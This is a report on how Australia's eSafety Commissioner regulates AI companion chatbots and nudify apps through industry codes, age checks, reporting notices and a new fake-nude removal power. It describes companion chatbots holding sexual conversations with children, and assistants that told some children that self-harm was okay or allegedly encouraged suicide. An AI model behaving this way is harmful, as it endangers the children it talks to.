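# Australia's eSafety Commissioner and the regulation of AI companion chatbots and nudify apps

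## The regulator, its powers and the two technologies

Australia regulates two consumer uses of generative AI, companion chatbots and "nudify" services, mainly through its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant. Her office and its staff are commonly called "eSafety". In 2025 her powers came from the *Online Safety Act 2021*, a federal law passed more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In September 2025 she registered the last of a group of industry codes that extend to companion chatbots, and the Communications Minister, Anika Wells, promised to restrict nudify tools. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law that covers AI chatbots and gives eSafety a power to act against nudify apps. The law is due to replace the codes.

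### The technologies and the recorded harm

An AI companion chatbot is a chatbot built or marketed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. According to eSafety's *AI chatbots and companions*, these apps simulate a personal relationship through text or speech and adapt to what a user tells them so that the replies feel personal. The chatbot can also be a feature of a larger service, such as a messaging app or an online game.

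A nudify service is an app or website that uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. Cyber Daily notes that the software works no matter how much clothing the person in the photograph is wearing. Someone can therefore make such an image of a classmate from the kind of picture most teenagers have already posted, without technical skill or private material.

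The best figures on harm concern these fake images. eSafety runs a complaints scheme for what it calls image-based abuse, the sharing of intimate images without consent. In June 2025 eSafety said that reports from people under 18 about digitally altered intimate images had more than doubled in the past 18 months, compared with the total for the seven years before. Four out of five of those reports involved female targets. The figures count complaints rather than incidents, so some of the growth may come from more people learning that the scheme exists. But when eSafety announced a formal warning to the provider of a nudify service, Inman Grant said that people under-report digital harms and called the reports "just the tip of the iceberg".

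School leaders and education bodies told eSafety that deepfake incidents were happening more often, and that children could easily get nudify apps and share the resulting images at school. Their feedback is consistent with the complaints data and helped prompt eSafety to issue new material for schools, but it is testimony and does not include a rate of incidents per school or per student.

There was less evidence on companion chatbots. In *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* (February 2025), eSafety said that children were using AI chatbots for hours daily, with access to unmoderated conversations about sex, drug-taking, self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. Inman Grant added that most of these chatbots were not designed with safety in mind. The Act set up no equivalent of the intimate-image complaints scheme for chatbot conversations, which may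 partly explain why there was no comparable series of reports. eSafety's study of how children use AI assistants and companions, *Talking to machines*, came out only after the codes were in place. When Inman Grant registered the codes, she was acting on an observed product risk and on concerns about how children used the products, with little measurement of how many Australian children had been harmed.

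### Minister and Commissioner

Wells, as minister, proposes legislation, and Parliament decides whether to pass it. The Commissioner, not the minister, decides whether to register a code or order a company to take down an image. The Commissioner also investigates companies and takes them to court.

The minister and the Commissioner have separate roles but influence each other's work. Under the Act, the minister appoints the Commissioner for up to five years and can renew the term. The minister also sets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, described below, and may give the Commissioner written directions about using her power to write industry standards. The Commissioner's office, in turn, advises the minister. In June 2025, for example, eSafety (2025) released its independent advice to Wells on the rules for the social media minimum age, a separate scheme that requires certain platforms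 to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

### Codes and standards

The Act sorts online material into two classes. Class 1 includes illegal material, such as depictions of child sexual abuse, and class 2 includes material that is legal for adults but restricted for children, such as mainstream pornography. Parliament said it intended industry to write the rules for handling both. It divided the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores, hosting companies and internet providers, and expected a body representing each section to draft an industry code.

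The Commissioner starts the process with a written request to the industry body, which must have at least 120 days to respond. The body publishes a draft code and takes comments from the public and companies for at least 30 days. The Commissioner may then register the code if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. Registration makes the code binding on every company in that section of the industry, including those that did not help draft it.

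That test gives her a good deal of leverage, as eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) shows. In April 2025 Inman Grant told the industry associations that, in her preliminary view, their drafts on age-restricted material fell short, and gave them a month to revise. In June she asked for further changes. One of her main concerns was that the measures on companion chatbots did not cover chatbot features inside messaging and social media services. She eventually registered all nine codes.

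If the industry's draft fails, the Commissioner can write the rules herself, as an industry standard. The Act allows this when:

- the industry body ignores the request, misses its progress targets or submits a draft without appropriate safeguards
- the Commissioner refuses to register the code
- no body represents that section of the industry, and none forms after public notice
- a code has been registered for at least 180 days, has proved deficient, and the industry body has not fixed it after a written request

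Where a code and a standard conflict, the standard prevails.

eSafety had used both routes by 2025. In the first round, on the most serious class 1 material, it registered six of the eight drafts and replaced the other two with standards. One of these, the *Designated Internet Services* industry standard (2024), took effect on 22 December 2024. "Designated internet service" is the Act's residual category, which includes many apps and websites that are neither social media nor messaging services, as well as some generative AI services. A stand-alone nudify website would ordinarily belong there, but the standard deals with material such as child sexual exploitation and terrorist content, not fake nudes of adults.

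### Reporting notices and removal notices

The Basic Online Safety Expectations set out what the government expects online services to do, including taking reasonable steps to keep users safe, to minimise non-consensual intimate images and to keep children away from class 2 material. Under the Act, the Expectations create no duty that a court can enforce. However, eSafety can send a provider an enforceable notice requiring it to report on how far it has met them, either once or at regular intervals of 6 to 24 months.

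A provider that does not answer faces a formal warning, a fine or court action, and eSafety may publish a statement that the provider failed to comply. It may also publish a finding that a service has breached the Expectations themselves, which carries no fine but can damage a company's reputation. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued ruling against Telegram over failure to comply* records that eSafety sent the messaging company notices in March 2024 and fined it in February 2025. Telegram then had 28 days to pay, to ask eSafety to withdraw the fine or to seek more time. On 16 October 2025, eSafety used the same power to ask four providers of AI companions what they were doing to protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from encouragement of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

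Removal notices deal with individual images. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must first complain or lodge an objection with eSafety. If the complaint or objection meets the Act's conditions, eSafety can send a notice to the service showing the image, the company hosting it or the person who posted it. The recipient must take all reasonable steps to remove the image, or to stop hosting it, within 24 hours unless eSafety allows longer.

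The Act defines an intimate image broadly enough to cover deepfakes. The image must be one that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person's private parts or private activity, whether or not it has been altered. Consent must be express, voluntary and informed, and a child cannot give it. Even without a notice, a person who posts such an image, or threatens to, is liable to a civil penalty if either that person or the one depicted ordinarily lives in Australia.

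The weakness of removal notices against nudify services is their timing. A notice follows a complaint about a particular image, usually after other people have seen it, and the service that produced the image can make another within seconds. Under the Act, eSafety can also issue an app removal notice, which requires an app store to stop offering a particular app in Australia. But eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024) describes the target of such a notice as an app that facilitates the sharing of class 1 material, and an app that makes a fake nude of an adult and gives it to the user fits that description poorly. Removal notices are of little use against companion chatbots, because an intimate image must be a still or moving picture and most of the concern is about conversation. Codes and reporting notices were more useful for chatbots.

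### What happens when a company breaks a code

If a companion app skips an age check that its code requires, the company faces a civil penalty only if it then disobeys a written direction to comply. Under section 143 of the Act, the Commissioner can give that direction once satisfied that the company has contravened the code or is still doing so. Section 146 is stricter for standards, because a company can be penalised for a breach without first receiving a direction.

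eSafety's *Codes and Standards* (2025) sets out how the office works through a case. It monitors services and collects complaints, then investigates, and it can require people to produce documents or answer questions. Refusing without a lawful excuse is a criminal offence with a maximum of 12 months in prison. Once eSafety has decided that a breach occurred, it can:

- issue a formal warning, which compels nothing
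- accept an undertaking, a promise that a court can enforce
- give the direction to comply, which the company can challenge before the Administrative Review Tribunal

eSafety often begins with an informal request, because that tends to get the problem fixed faster. A company that fixes the problem after receiving a direction pays no penalty for the original breach of the code.

If the company disobeys, eSafety can issue an infringement notice, a fixed fine that doesn't require a court. At 2025 rates, the fine for a company was A$19,800 for each alleged contravention. eSafety must go to court for a civil penalty, which can be larger, or an injunction. In extreme cases, it can ask the Federal Court to order the service to stop operating in Australia. That order requires at least two contraventions of a civil penalty provision within 12 months and a significant risk to community safety as a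 result. Breaking a code does not count as such a contravention unless the company also disobeys a direction.

Australian law expresses fines in penalty units, each worth A$330 in 2025. The maximum for disobeying a direction on a code, or for breaching a standard, is 30,000 units, and a court can order a corporation to pay five times the individual maximum:

30,000 × A$330 = A$9.9 million for an individual

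A$9.9 million × 5 = A$49.5 million for a corporation

Sources give both figures as the maximum penalty. HSF Kramer's law firm briefing *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) gives A$9.9 million, which matches the sum before the corporate multiplier. *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives A$49.5 million, as does eSafety itself, and this is the correct figure for a company. Summaries that give either figure as the penalty for breaching a code omit the direction that has to come first.

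Until December 2024 the maximum penalty was 500 units, or A$825,000 for a company. The *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024*, which also introduced the under-16 rule, raised the maximum sixtyfold for breaches of codes and standards but left it unchanged for reporting and removal notices.

| Power | Who must comply | What attracts a penalty | Maximum, individual | Maximum, company |
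|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry code | Companies in that section of the industry | Disobeying a direction to comply | A$9.9 million | A$49.5 million |
| Industry standard | Companies in that section of the industry | Breaching the standard | A$9.9 million | A$49.5 million |
| Reporting notice | The service that receives it | Failing to report as required | A$165,000 | A$825,000 |
| Removal notice for an intimate image | The service, the host or the person who posted | Failing to take reasonable steps in time | A$165,000 | A$825,000 |

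The gap narrows when someone misses a deadline in a notice, because each further day counts as a separate contravention. A company that ignored a removal notice for 60 days could in theory also face a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. The 2024 amendments removed this daily rule for codes and standards when they raised the maximum.

### Criminal law on deepfakes

The Online Safety Act is civil law and its penalties are financial, but some of the conduct it covers is also a crime. The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 made it a federal offence to send or post sexual material of an adult online without that person's consent, whether the material is real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made the image.

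The federal offence applies only if the image is transmitted. A man who made a fake nude of a colleague and kept it to himself did not commit the offence, though some state laws also covered making the image. In September 2025 it was generally not a crime in Australia to build a nudify tool, advertise one or charge for its use.

The law is much stricter where the person depicted is under 18. Federal offences cover producing, possessing and sharing child abuse material, with penalties of up to 15 years in prison. eSafety has stressed that creating an intimate image of a minor is illegal, including with AI tools. In a LinkedIn post of 27 June 2025, which Cyber Daily reported, Inman Grant warned parents that such behaviour could lead to criminal charges and urged schools to report allegations to the police. A teenager who used a nudify app on a classmate's photograph could be prosecuted for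 a single image, while the business that sold the app generally committed no offence by offering it.

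## The 2025 codes on companion chatbots and age checks

eSafety and five industry associations took fourteen months to produce the codes that cover companion chatbots. In July 2024 eSafety asked the associations for rules to keep children away from pornography, high-impact violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The associations included the Digital Industry Group (DIGI), which represents companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok. They published drafts and took public comments from 22 October to 22 November 2024, as eSafety records.

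The final drafts were due that December, but the industry asked for more time and submitted them in February and March 2025. Inman Grant objected to the drafts in April, partly over AI companions that simulate sexual interactions with children. According to eSafety, she also objected that the drafts left parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default. Several codes had no age checks, so she could not be confident that children would get the settings meant for them.

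The associations resubmitted in May. Inman Grant registered the codes for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers on 27 June and held back the other six for further changes. If those fell short, eSafety quoted her as saying, she would move to mandatory standards. She registered the remaining six on 9 September. The obligations began in stages:

- 27 December 2025: most rules for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers
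- 9 March 2026: most rules in the other six codes, including those on chatbots
- 27 June 2026: age checks for people logged in to search engines
- 9 September 2026: age checks for 18+ apps in app stores

### From risk assessment to age check

The eSafety code that applies depends on the type of service that offers the chatbot. A stand-alone companion app comes under the *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025). A social network with a companion feature comes under the *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026), and a messaging app or online game comes under the *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025). The steps are similar in all three codes, but the definitions differ.

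The common terms in eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) cover a chatbot feature inside a social or messaging service only if it is designed to simulate a friendship or intimate relationship. They exclude assistants that complete tasks or give factual answers. The stand-alone code applies its generative AI rules to any service capable of producing restricted material, whether or not it simulates a relationship, unless the provider's controls make that risk "immaterial". A general-purpose chatbot with its own website can therefore come under the code even if nobody markets it as a companion.

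The restricted material falls into five categories:

- online pornography, mostly sexually explicit images and video
- high-impact descriptions of sexual activity, including in text
- material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, or explains how to do them
- shocking or gratuitous images of real or realistic violence
- encouragement of, or instructions for, killing or seriously injuring someone

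Sexual role play with a companion chatbot would usually belong in the second category, because most of it is text. None of the five categories covers emotional dependence or how many hours a child spends talking to a chatbot.

For each category of material, the provider estimates the risk that Australian children will use the service to generate it. The provider must put its method and reasons in writing and use people with relevant expertise. These people consider factors including what the service permits, who is likely to use it, how many children hold accounts and what safeguards exist. The provider had until 9 September 2026 to finish its first assessment.

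A service is in Tier 1 for a category of material if the risk is high, Tier 2 if it is moderate and Tier 3 if it is low. A service whose main purpose is to generate material in a category is automatically in Tier 1 for it. A provider can't escape a duty by understating its risk, because the tier ultimately depends on the criteria in the code, and eSafety can ask for the provider's reasoning.

In Tier 1 the provider must check ages and keep out anyone it identifies as a child, where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. It can require the check for the whole service or only for the function that generates restricted material. In Tier 2 it must either check ages or use content safeguards, which means blocking restricted outputs, testing its models regularly and fixing the problems it finds. Neither duty applies in Tier 3.

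Providers in the top two tiers must also provide reporting tools, enforce their terms of use and have enough staff to oversee safety. eSafety can demand a report on how they comply, but no report is due before 9 March 2027.

Suppose a hypothetical app offers romantic partners, allows sexual role play and lets anyone join with an email address. Its main purpose is romance, so it isn't automatically in Tier 1 and the company has to assess its risk. Teenagers are likely to try the app and can join freely, which points to Tier 1 for sexual descriptions, and for pornography too if the app makes explicit images. Its self-harm risk might be moderate, but checking age before anyone can use the app would satisfy the duties for both sexual and self-harm material. The company could instead keep younger users by requiring the age check only for sexual role play and filtering self-harm material for everyone.

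A general-purpose chatbot might help with homework and programming, ban erotica and filter its replies. The generative AI rules don't apply if the filters work well enough to make the risk immaterial, but if users can get around the filters with a little effort, the company has to do the risk assessment. Many children use the chatbot, which raises the risk, but the filters lower it, so Tier 2 is a plausible result. The company could then meet the main duty by improving the filters, without checking ages. If it later added an adult mode that allowed erotica, it would have to reassess the risk and would probably need an age check for that mode.

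### Which age checks count

The common terms name several acceptable methods:

- matching a person to photo identification
- estimating age from a face
- checking a credit card
- using a digital identity wallet
- asking a parent to confirm the child's age
- estimating age with AI from other data

A provider can also rely on an age signal from another company, or from one of its own services if the user has agreed to share it. Asking users for their age is not enough, and neither is banning children in the terms of use. The method must include reasonable steps to establish whether someone is at least 18, and the provider should consider the method's accuracy, reliability and fairness. A check is not inadequate merely because some children get past it.

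Providers must also consider whether the check complies with privacy law and whether its effect on privacy is proportionate to the safety aim. Where several laws require age checks on the same product, they must consider how to minimise the personal information they collect. According to eSafety, the codes don't require a company to verify anyone's real identity, weaken encryption or monitor private communications between users. The limit on monitoring gives little privacy to someone talking to a companion chatbot. The codes define a user as a natural person, which a chatbot isn't, so a company can scan those conversations for restricted material without crossing that limit.

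These privacy terms are fairly weak. The codes suggest a privacy impact assessment but don't require one, and the privacy clauses set no deadline for deleting a scanned licence or a selfie. They leave the timing of deletion to general privacy law, which a separate regulator enforces.

### What four companion companies told eSafety

In October 2025, eSafety sent reporting notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It asked about July to September 2025, before the chatbot rules took effect. Its questions covered age checks, enforcement of terms of use, safety staff, training data, testing, and the filtering of what users typed and what the models produced. When it announced the notices, eSafety warned that a company that failed to answer could face a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day.

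All four answered. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* concluded that none had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings, users stating their own age, or both. The table sets out some of the other answers and changes the companies reported.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
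| Referred users to help when it detected self-harm in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Filtered prompts for self-harm | All models | Some models | Half of models | No models |
| Reported change | Age checks, and no chat for Australian under-18s | No free access in Australia | Age-check and detection improvements, made or planned | Blocked Australian users |

Nomi had only seven employees. Nomi and Chub AI had staff test some of their models for dangerous behaviour, but not all of them. Before Chub AI left, Australians who searched for some of its companions saw the notice "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN".

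eSafety did not test any of the answers. The admissions are probably more reliable than the assurances, since a company has little reason to invent a missing safeguard. Chai's answers show the difficulty. It said that when it detected self-harm, a separate model replied with "resources and de-escalation", yet eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to help. Inman Grant has since argued that regulators need powers to examine such systems themselves. In November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she said that company policies and assurances were not enough to establish whether safeguards worked.

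### Changes and enforcement around March 2026

Most of the known changes came before the chatbot rules took effect. Chub AI blocked Australia on 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety sent the notices, so the notices can't have caused the block. eSafety says the company decided to do this while the office was engaging with providers about child protection. Character.AI introduced age checks in early 2026 and ended its chat service for Australian under-18s. Chai told eSafety that it offered no free access in Australia as of 8 March, the day before the code began. Australians could still download the app and pay to chat. The codes accept credit card checks as a form of age check, but a subscription alone isn't one.

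The timing suggests that the approaching deadline influenced Character.AI and Chai, but both were also answering eSafety's questions, so it is hard to tell how much each pressure mattered. In February 2026, Apple announced its own age checks for 18+ apps in Australia. These could help keep children out of companion apps rated 18+, but they don't cover companions on the web.

eSafety has not identified a companion chatbot as the target of any published enforcement action under the codes. Its *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists three cases under the age-restricted material codes up to 6 November 2026, all with names withheld. In the May case, eSafety (2026) gave a nudify service 14 days to introduce stronger protections for children. In June, eSafety listed another AI service for breaching the same age-check rules. In the November case, a service covered by the messaging and gaming code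 had failed to assess its risks or give eSafety its risk profile.

Because the names were withheld, the June or November case may have involved a companion chatbot. But eSafety has published no fine or court penalty against a companion provider under the codes. The May case is relevant to companion apps because a stand-alone app in Tier 1 has the same duty to check ages as the nudify service did.

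A company with reasonable grounds for missing the March date, such as major engineering work, was not in breach if it could show eSafety that it was working to comply by 9 September 2026. By early November, only two months had passed since the September date.

### Inman Grant's case and the evidence for it

Inman Grant argued that companies released companion chatbots without adequate safeguards and that children found them easily. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, she said many of the apps were free and advertised on mainstream services. She said she did not want young Australians to become "casualties of powerful technologies", and warned that excessive, sexualised use could interfere with children's social and emotional development.

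The Commissioner's best-known claim is that some children as young as 10 spend up to five hours a day with chatbots, at times in sexual conversations. According to eSafety, she attributed this in June 2025 to "anecdotal reports from school nurses", and she again called the reports anecdotal in September. She did not say how many nurses or children were involved, so the claim is evidence that school staff had seen some extreme cases, but it can't show how common they are.

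eSafety's later survey gives a better idea of scale. In 2026 the office surveyed a demographically representative group of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. eSafety found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion at some point, but only 8% had used a companion, or around 200,000 children nationally. Just 4% had used a companion in the previous four weeks. Character.AI was the most popular, with 5% having tried it.

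Among children who had used either kind of app, 20% did so at least daily. This figure measures how often they used the apps, not for how long, so it can't confirm or refute the five-hour figure. Among users aged 13 to 17, 4% said an assistant or companion had chatted with them about kissing or sex. Among users aged 10 to 17, 3% said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them. These figures combine assistants and companions, so the rates for companion apps alone could be higher.

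Children also use ordinary assistants for personal matters. Just over half of those who had used either kind of app had done so for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes", which include getting health advice and talking about feelings. The codes define a companion feature by how the company designed the chatbot, so the messaging code's companion rules would not apply to a task assistant inside a messaging app, even if a child confided in it.

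The evidence on suicide is narrower. Inman Grant referred to reports that chatbots had "allegedly encouraged" suicidal thoughts and self-harm. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* described a US lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the death of a 16-year-old boy. That case supports her concern about chatbots in general, but ChatGPT isn't specifically a companion chatbot, and a lawsuit can't show how often such harm occurs.

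The evidence for requiring safeguards is stronger because it comes from the companies' own answers. A regulator can act on missing safeguards without a national estimate of harm, but it would need one to judge how much harm the codes prevent.

### Responses to the codes

The industry bodies that drafted the codes called them a "significant step forward in making the internet safer", AAP reported, and DIGI's Jennifer Duxbury said families would gain stronger protections "without losing the benefits of digital services". Inman Grant presented the codes as proof that co-regulation could work. Both sides had reason to call the process a success, so their statements are not independent evidence that the codes will work.

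The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, was more guarded. Its commentary *Australian regulator takes aim at chatbots* noted that the Commissioner was "at pains to point out" that industry had developed the codes. Industry did draft them, but her description leaves out how much pressure she applied between April and September.

The companion companies responded mainly in their answers to the notices. One disagreement was over sentiment analysis, software that looks for signs of distress in what a user writes. Chai said it deliberately avoided the method because it was unsuitable for "fiction storytelling", where a dark message may be part of the plot. Nomi said its models learned to recognise distress during training. eSafety replied that some methods struggle to identify intent, but that a properly tuned language model can interpret context and detect when a conversation turns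 toward self-harm. Character.AI said it was developing such a system.

Critics of age checks worry about personal data and about children losing access to useful services. The Senate sent the search engine code to a committee inquiry in August 2025, together with the social media minimum age. eSafety responds to the privacy concern by pointing to the proportionality test in the codes and to the Privacy Act, though it says only that "many" of the services have to follow that Act. It also notes that people can avoid the check by using a search engine without logging in.

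eSafety says the codes set up protections for children and do not seek to restrict their use of online platforms. That is a fair description, since a provider can limit age checks to the restricted function. But companies can go further than the codes require, as Character.AI did when it closed its chat to Australian under-18s. Chub AI's block also shut out adults who could lawfully have used the service. Such blocks usually rely on a user's IP address, so a teenager can get past one with a VPN.

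The argument over regulatory reach continued in November 2026 with the Digital Duty of Care bill. iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reported that eSafety dismissed the free-speech objection and argued that internet companies rely on engagement to make money.

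## Restricting nudify and stalking apps

On 2 September 2025 Wells promised to restrict access to nudify services and "undetectable online stalking tools". She said the Australian Government would work out the method with industry. Its statement set no deadline and described no new power.

Wells wanted technology companies to keep the tools off the market, much as the social media minimum age makes platforms responsible for keeping under-16s out. Existing laws punished people who stalked someone or distributed explicit images without consent, but only after the abuse had happened. She promised that the reforms would not inadvertently affect "legitimate and consent-based" AI and tracking services, which presumably include family location-sharing apps. She admitted that the plan "won't eliminate the problem of abusive technology in one fell swoop".

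The idea came from Delia Rickard's independent review of the Online Safety Act, which recommended that the government explore how to prohibit search engines and app stores from "surfacing, selling or distributing" nudify and stalking apps. Wells promised only to restrict access to them, which is closer to what Parliament eventually passed. Rintoul, in *Deepfake abuse app ban*, reported the announcement as a plan to ban the apps, and eSafety later called it an intention to legislate a ban on nudify services.

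Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed a criminal law instead. Her *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* would have made it a crime to download or supply tools for creating child abuse material. Chaney (2025) said the new offences would also cover people who create or train such tools.

Her bill could have sent the maker of a tool to prison, which Wells did not propose, but it did not cover tools for making fake nudes of adults. It would also have been hard to enforce against companies overseas, and the two nudify providers whose location eSafety has disclosed were based in the UK and Argentina. App stores and search engines are easier to regulate because they do business in Australia. Parliament could have adopted both approaches.

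### Enforcement before the new power

eSafety had already begun to act against nudify services under the existing rules.

| Date | Provider | Rule | eSafety's step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | UK company | Industry standard on child sexual exploitation and terrorist material | Formal warning | Withdrew three services, which later returned under a new owner with age checks |
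| 19 May 2026 | Argentina-based company | Age-restricted material code | Direction to comply within 14 days | Australians lost access to three services |
| June 2026 | Another provider | Age-restricted material code | Direction to comply | Promised to comply within three weeks |

eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) to the UK company has the same date as Wells's announcement. eSafety found the company in breach because it had no effective systems to deter people from generating child sexual exploitation material, did not prevent its AI from producing it and could not automatically detect it in the results. The company also did not give Australian users the required information about eSafety.

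eSafety had concluded from reports it received that Australian students were using the services to make fake nudes of other students. It said the company advertised "schoolgirl" and "sex mode" options and the ability to undress "any girl". That marketing would have made it hard for the company to argue that it had not foreseen people using the services to make nude images of children.

In November eSafety announced that the company had withdrawn the services, which had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company had not been fined or ordered to leave, but eSafety could have taken it straight to court for breaching a standard, which may have influenced its decision to withdraw.

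The May 2026 case was about who could use the service. eSafety had contacted the Argentina-based provider soon after the age-check rules began in March and received no reply. The direction cited the provider's failure to check users' ages both before they could generate restricted material and before they could see pornography. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reported eSafety's 26 June announcement that this service and two associated ones had withdrawn. Their landing pages stayed up, but the content was blurred and Australians could not log in. The services said they would stay offline in Australia until they had suitable age checks.

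Traffic to the Argentina-based service had risen sharply in the six months before the direction, to nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month in March. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* put the figure at 50,000 in June. The increase began at about the time the UK company's services left. Some users of those services may have moved to the Argentina-based one, although eSafety didn't say so and it may have been growing anyway.

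The June direction went to another nudify provider and is almost certainly the June case on eSafety's enforcement list. That leaves the November case as the only one under the age-restricted codes that might involve a companion chatbot. eSafety then said the seven most-used nudify services in Australia had withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Not all seven had gone, since the three from the UK company were operating again.

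The age-check rules can keep a 15-year-old from using a nudify service, but an adult who passes the check can still upload a photograph of a colleague. The industry standard doesn't cover fake nudes of adults. Inman Grant said nudify services had "absolutely no positive use case", but the code she was enforcing allowed them to stay open to adults. She acknowledged that age checks were "by no means a silver bullet" and argued for adding "friction", including by making it harder for the services to earn money.

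eSafety also went after the supply of AI models. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, hosted some that Australians had downloaded to make child sexual exploitation material. After eSafety raised concerns, eSafety (2025) reported, Hugging Face changed its terms so that account holders must take steps to minimise such misuse of the models they upload. The company must enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach, or it risks enforcement action itself. The change can't affect copies that people have already downloaded and can run on their own computers.

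When Inman Grant announced the first warning, she said deepfake abuse was "erupting across Australian schools almost weekly" and welcomed the government's plan for new powers. That frequency was her description, not a published count. She also cited experts' estimates that nudify services earn tens of millions of dollars worldwide, which would give their owners good reason to return after withdrawing or move to a new address.

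### Grok and the general-purpose problem

In January 2026 eSafety faced reports that people were using Grok, the AI chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of women and, in some reported cases, children. This case was harder because X was not a nudify service and most people used it for other things.

eSafety said it had gone from "almost none to several" reports about Grok in a couple of weeks. In Rintoul, in *Australia's eSafety Commissioner 'deeply concerned' by sexual images created by Grok*, Inman Grant said reports of harmful AI content on X had doubled since late 2025. Both statements describe an increase from a small base. The same article described a surge of such images "flooding" X, so the number of complaints was probably a poor guide to the number of images.

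eSafety wrote to X to ask what safeguards it had against this misuse, according to Capital Brief. The office said it would issue removal notices for images that met the legal threshold, and it pointed out that X and Grok already had duties to detect and remove child sexual exploitation material. Emails released by eSafety (2026) show that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, also contacted Inman Grant about its own urgent approach to X and its sister company xAI. She suggested that the two offices compare notes and see how they could "leverage our respective approaches".

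eSafety's list of code and standard cases, which runs to 6 November 2026, names no action against X or xAI over Grok. The list doesn't include removal notices, so eSafety may still have ordered X to take down individual images.

The child-protection group ICMEC Australia wanted more than removals. Its *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI* (2026) called the episode "a platform governance failure" and described the response as largely reactive. It criticised safeguards adjusted after the event, blocks that applied only in some countries and statements that shifted responsibility to users.

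### The fake-nude removal power

The government set out its new power in an exposure draft, a version of a bill released for comment. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), dated 8 September, has a new section 86B on "fake nude material". Before using it, eSafety must be satisfied on reasonable grounds that one of two things is true of an app or website:

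- its designer's predominant purpose was to generate fake nude material
- people are predominantly using it to generate fake nude material

eSafety may then send a notice to an app store or search engine. The notice can require the company to remove the app, remove links to the app or website, or remove advertising, information or access. The company has 24 hours, unless eSafety allows longer, and must comply as far as it is capable of doing so. It can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision.

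Section 86B does not require a complaint from a victim, so eSafety could use it before a particular person has been harmed. The section also covers tools that make fake nudes of adults, which the older app removal notice was poorly suited to.

The maximum penalty in the draft is 6,000 penalty units. For a company, at the 2025 rate, that comes to:

6,000 × A$330 × 5 = A$9.9 million

This is 12 times the 2025 maximum of A$825,000 for a company that disobeyed an intimate-image removal notice, and close to the A$10 million that Rickard's review recommended.

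Ministers and the press described the power more broadly than the draft did. According to Cyber Daily, Albanese said eSafety would be able to issue removal notices for nudify apps. McConvey (2026) wrote in *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability* of notices to the websites and apps themselves. Section 86B does not provide for a notice to the maker or a penalty for running the service, so a nudify company can lose its place in an app store without breaking this part of the law.

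Section 86B of the draft also doesn't mention consent, and the draft's definitions don't explain what counts as fake nude material. A service that makes nude images only of consenting adults or invented people might therefore fall within the power. Wells's promise to protect consent-based AI would then depend on eSafety's discretion and the tribunal.

The House of Representatives amended the bill, so the final law may differ from the draft, but the main elements appear to have survived. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, the power was in effect by early December 2026 and applied to apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nudes. The article also mentions "removal and blocking notices", but section 86B of the draft does not include blocking. "Blocking" may be shorthand for an order that cuts off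 access through an app store or search engine. If it means that internet providers must block a website, the final power is considerably stronger than the draft's.

### Three cases

A dedicated nudify website is easy to classify because its name, advertising and features would normally show what it is for. Adding a few harmless tools wouldn't exempt it, because the second part of the test concerns how people use the site. eSafety could have the site removed from search results within a day. If the owner moved it to a new address, eSafety would probably need to identify the new site and send another notice.

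A general image generator would usually fall outside the power, because the word "predominantly" makes the power depend on the share of misuse rather than the amount. If a generator makes 10 million images a month and 2% of them are fake nudes, it produces 200,000 fake nudes, far more than a small nudify site might, but 98% of its output is something else. The test protects ordinary AI products from removal, but it also means eSafety almost certainly couldn't have used the power against Grok in January 2026.

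The wider duty of care is supposed to deal with services like these. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) says the duty will cover image generators. However, the September draft's list of "seriously harmful" material names child sexual abuse material but not fake nudes of adults. Fake nudes of adults might count as conduct intended to cause serious harm by harassing someone, or the minister could add them to the list.

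The power is weakest when someone reaches a nudify site by a direct link. If one student sends the address to a group chat, the others can open it without a search engine or an app store. Under the draft, eSafety could remove the site from search results so that fewer people come across it, but only a block by internet providers would affect people who have the link.

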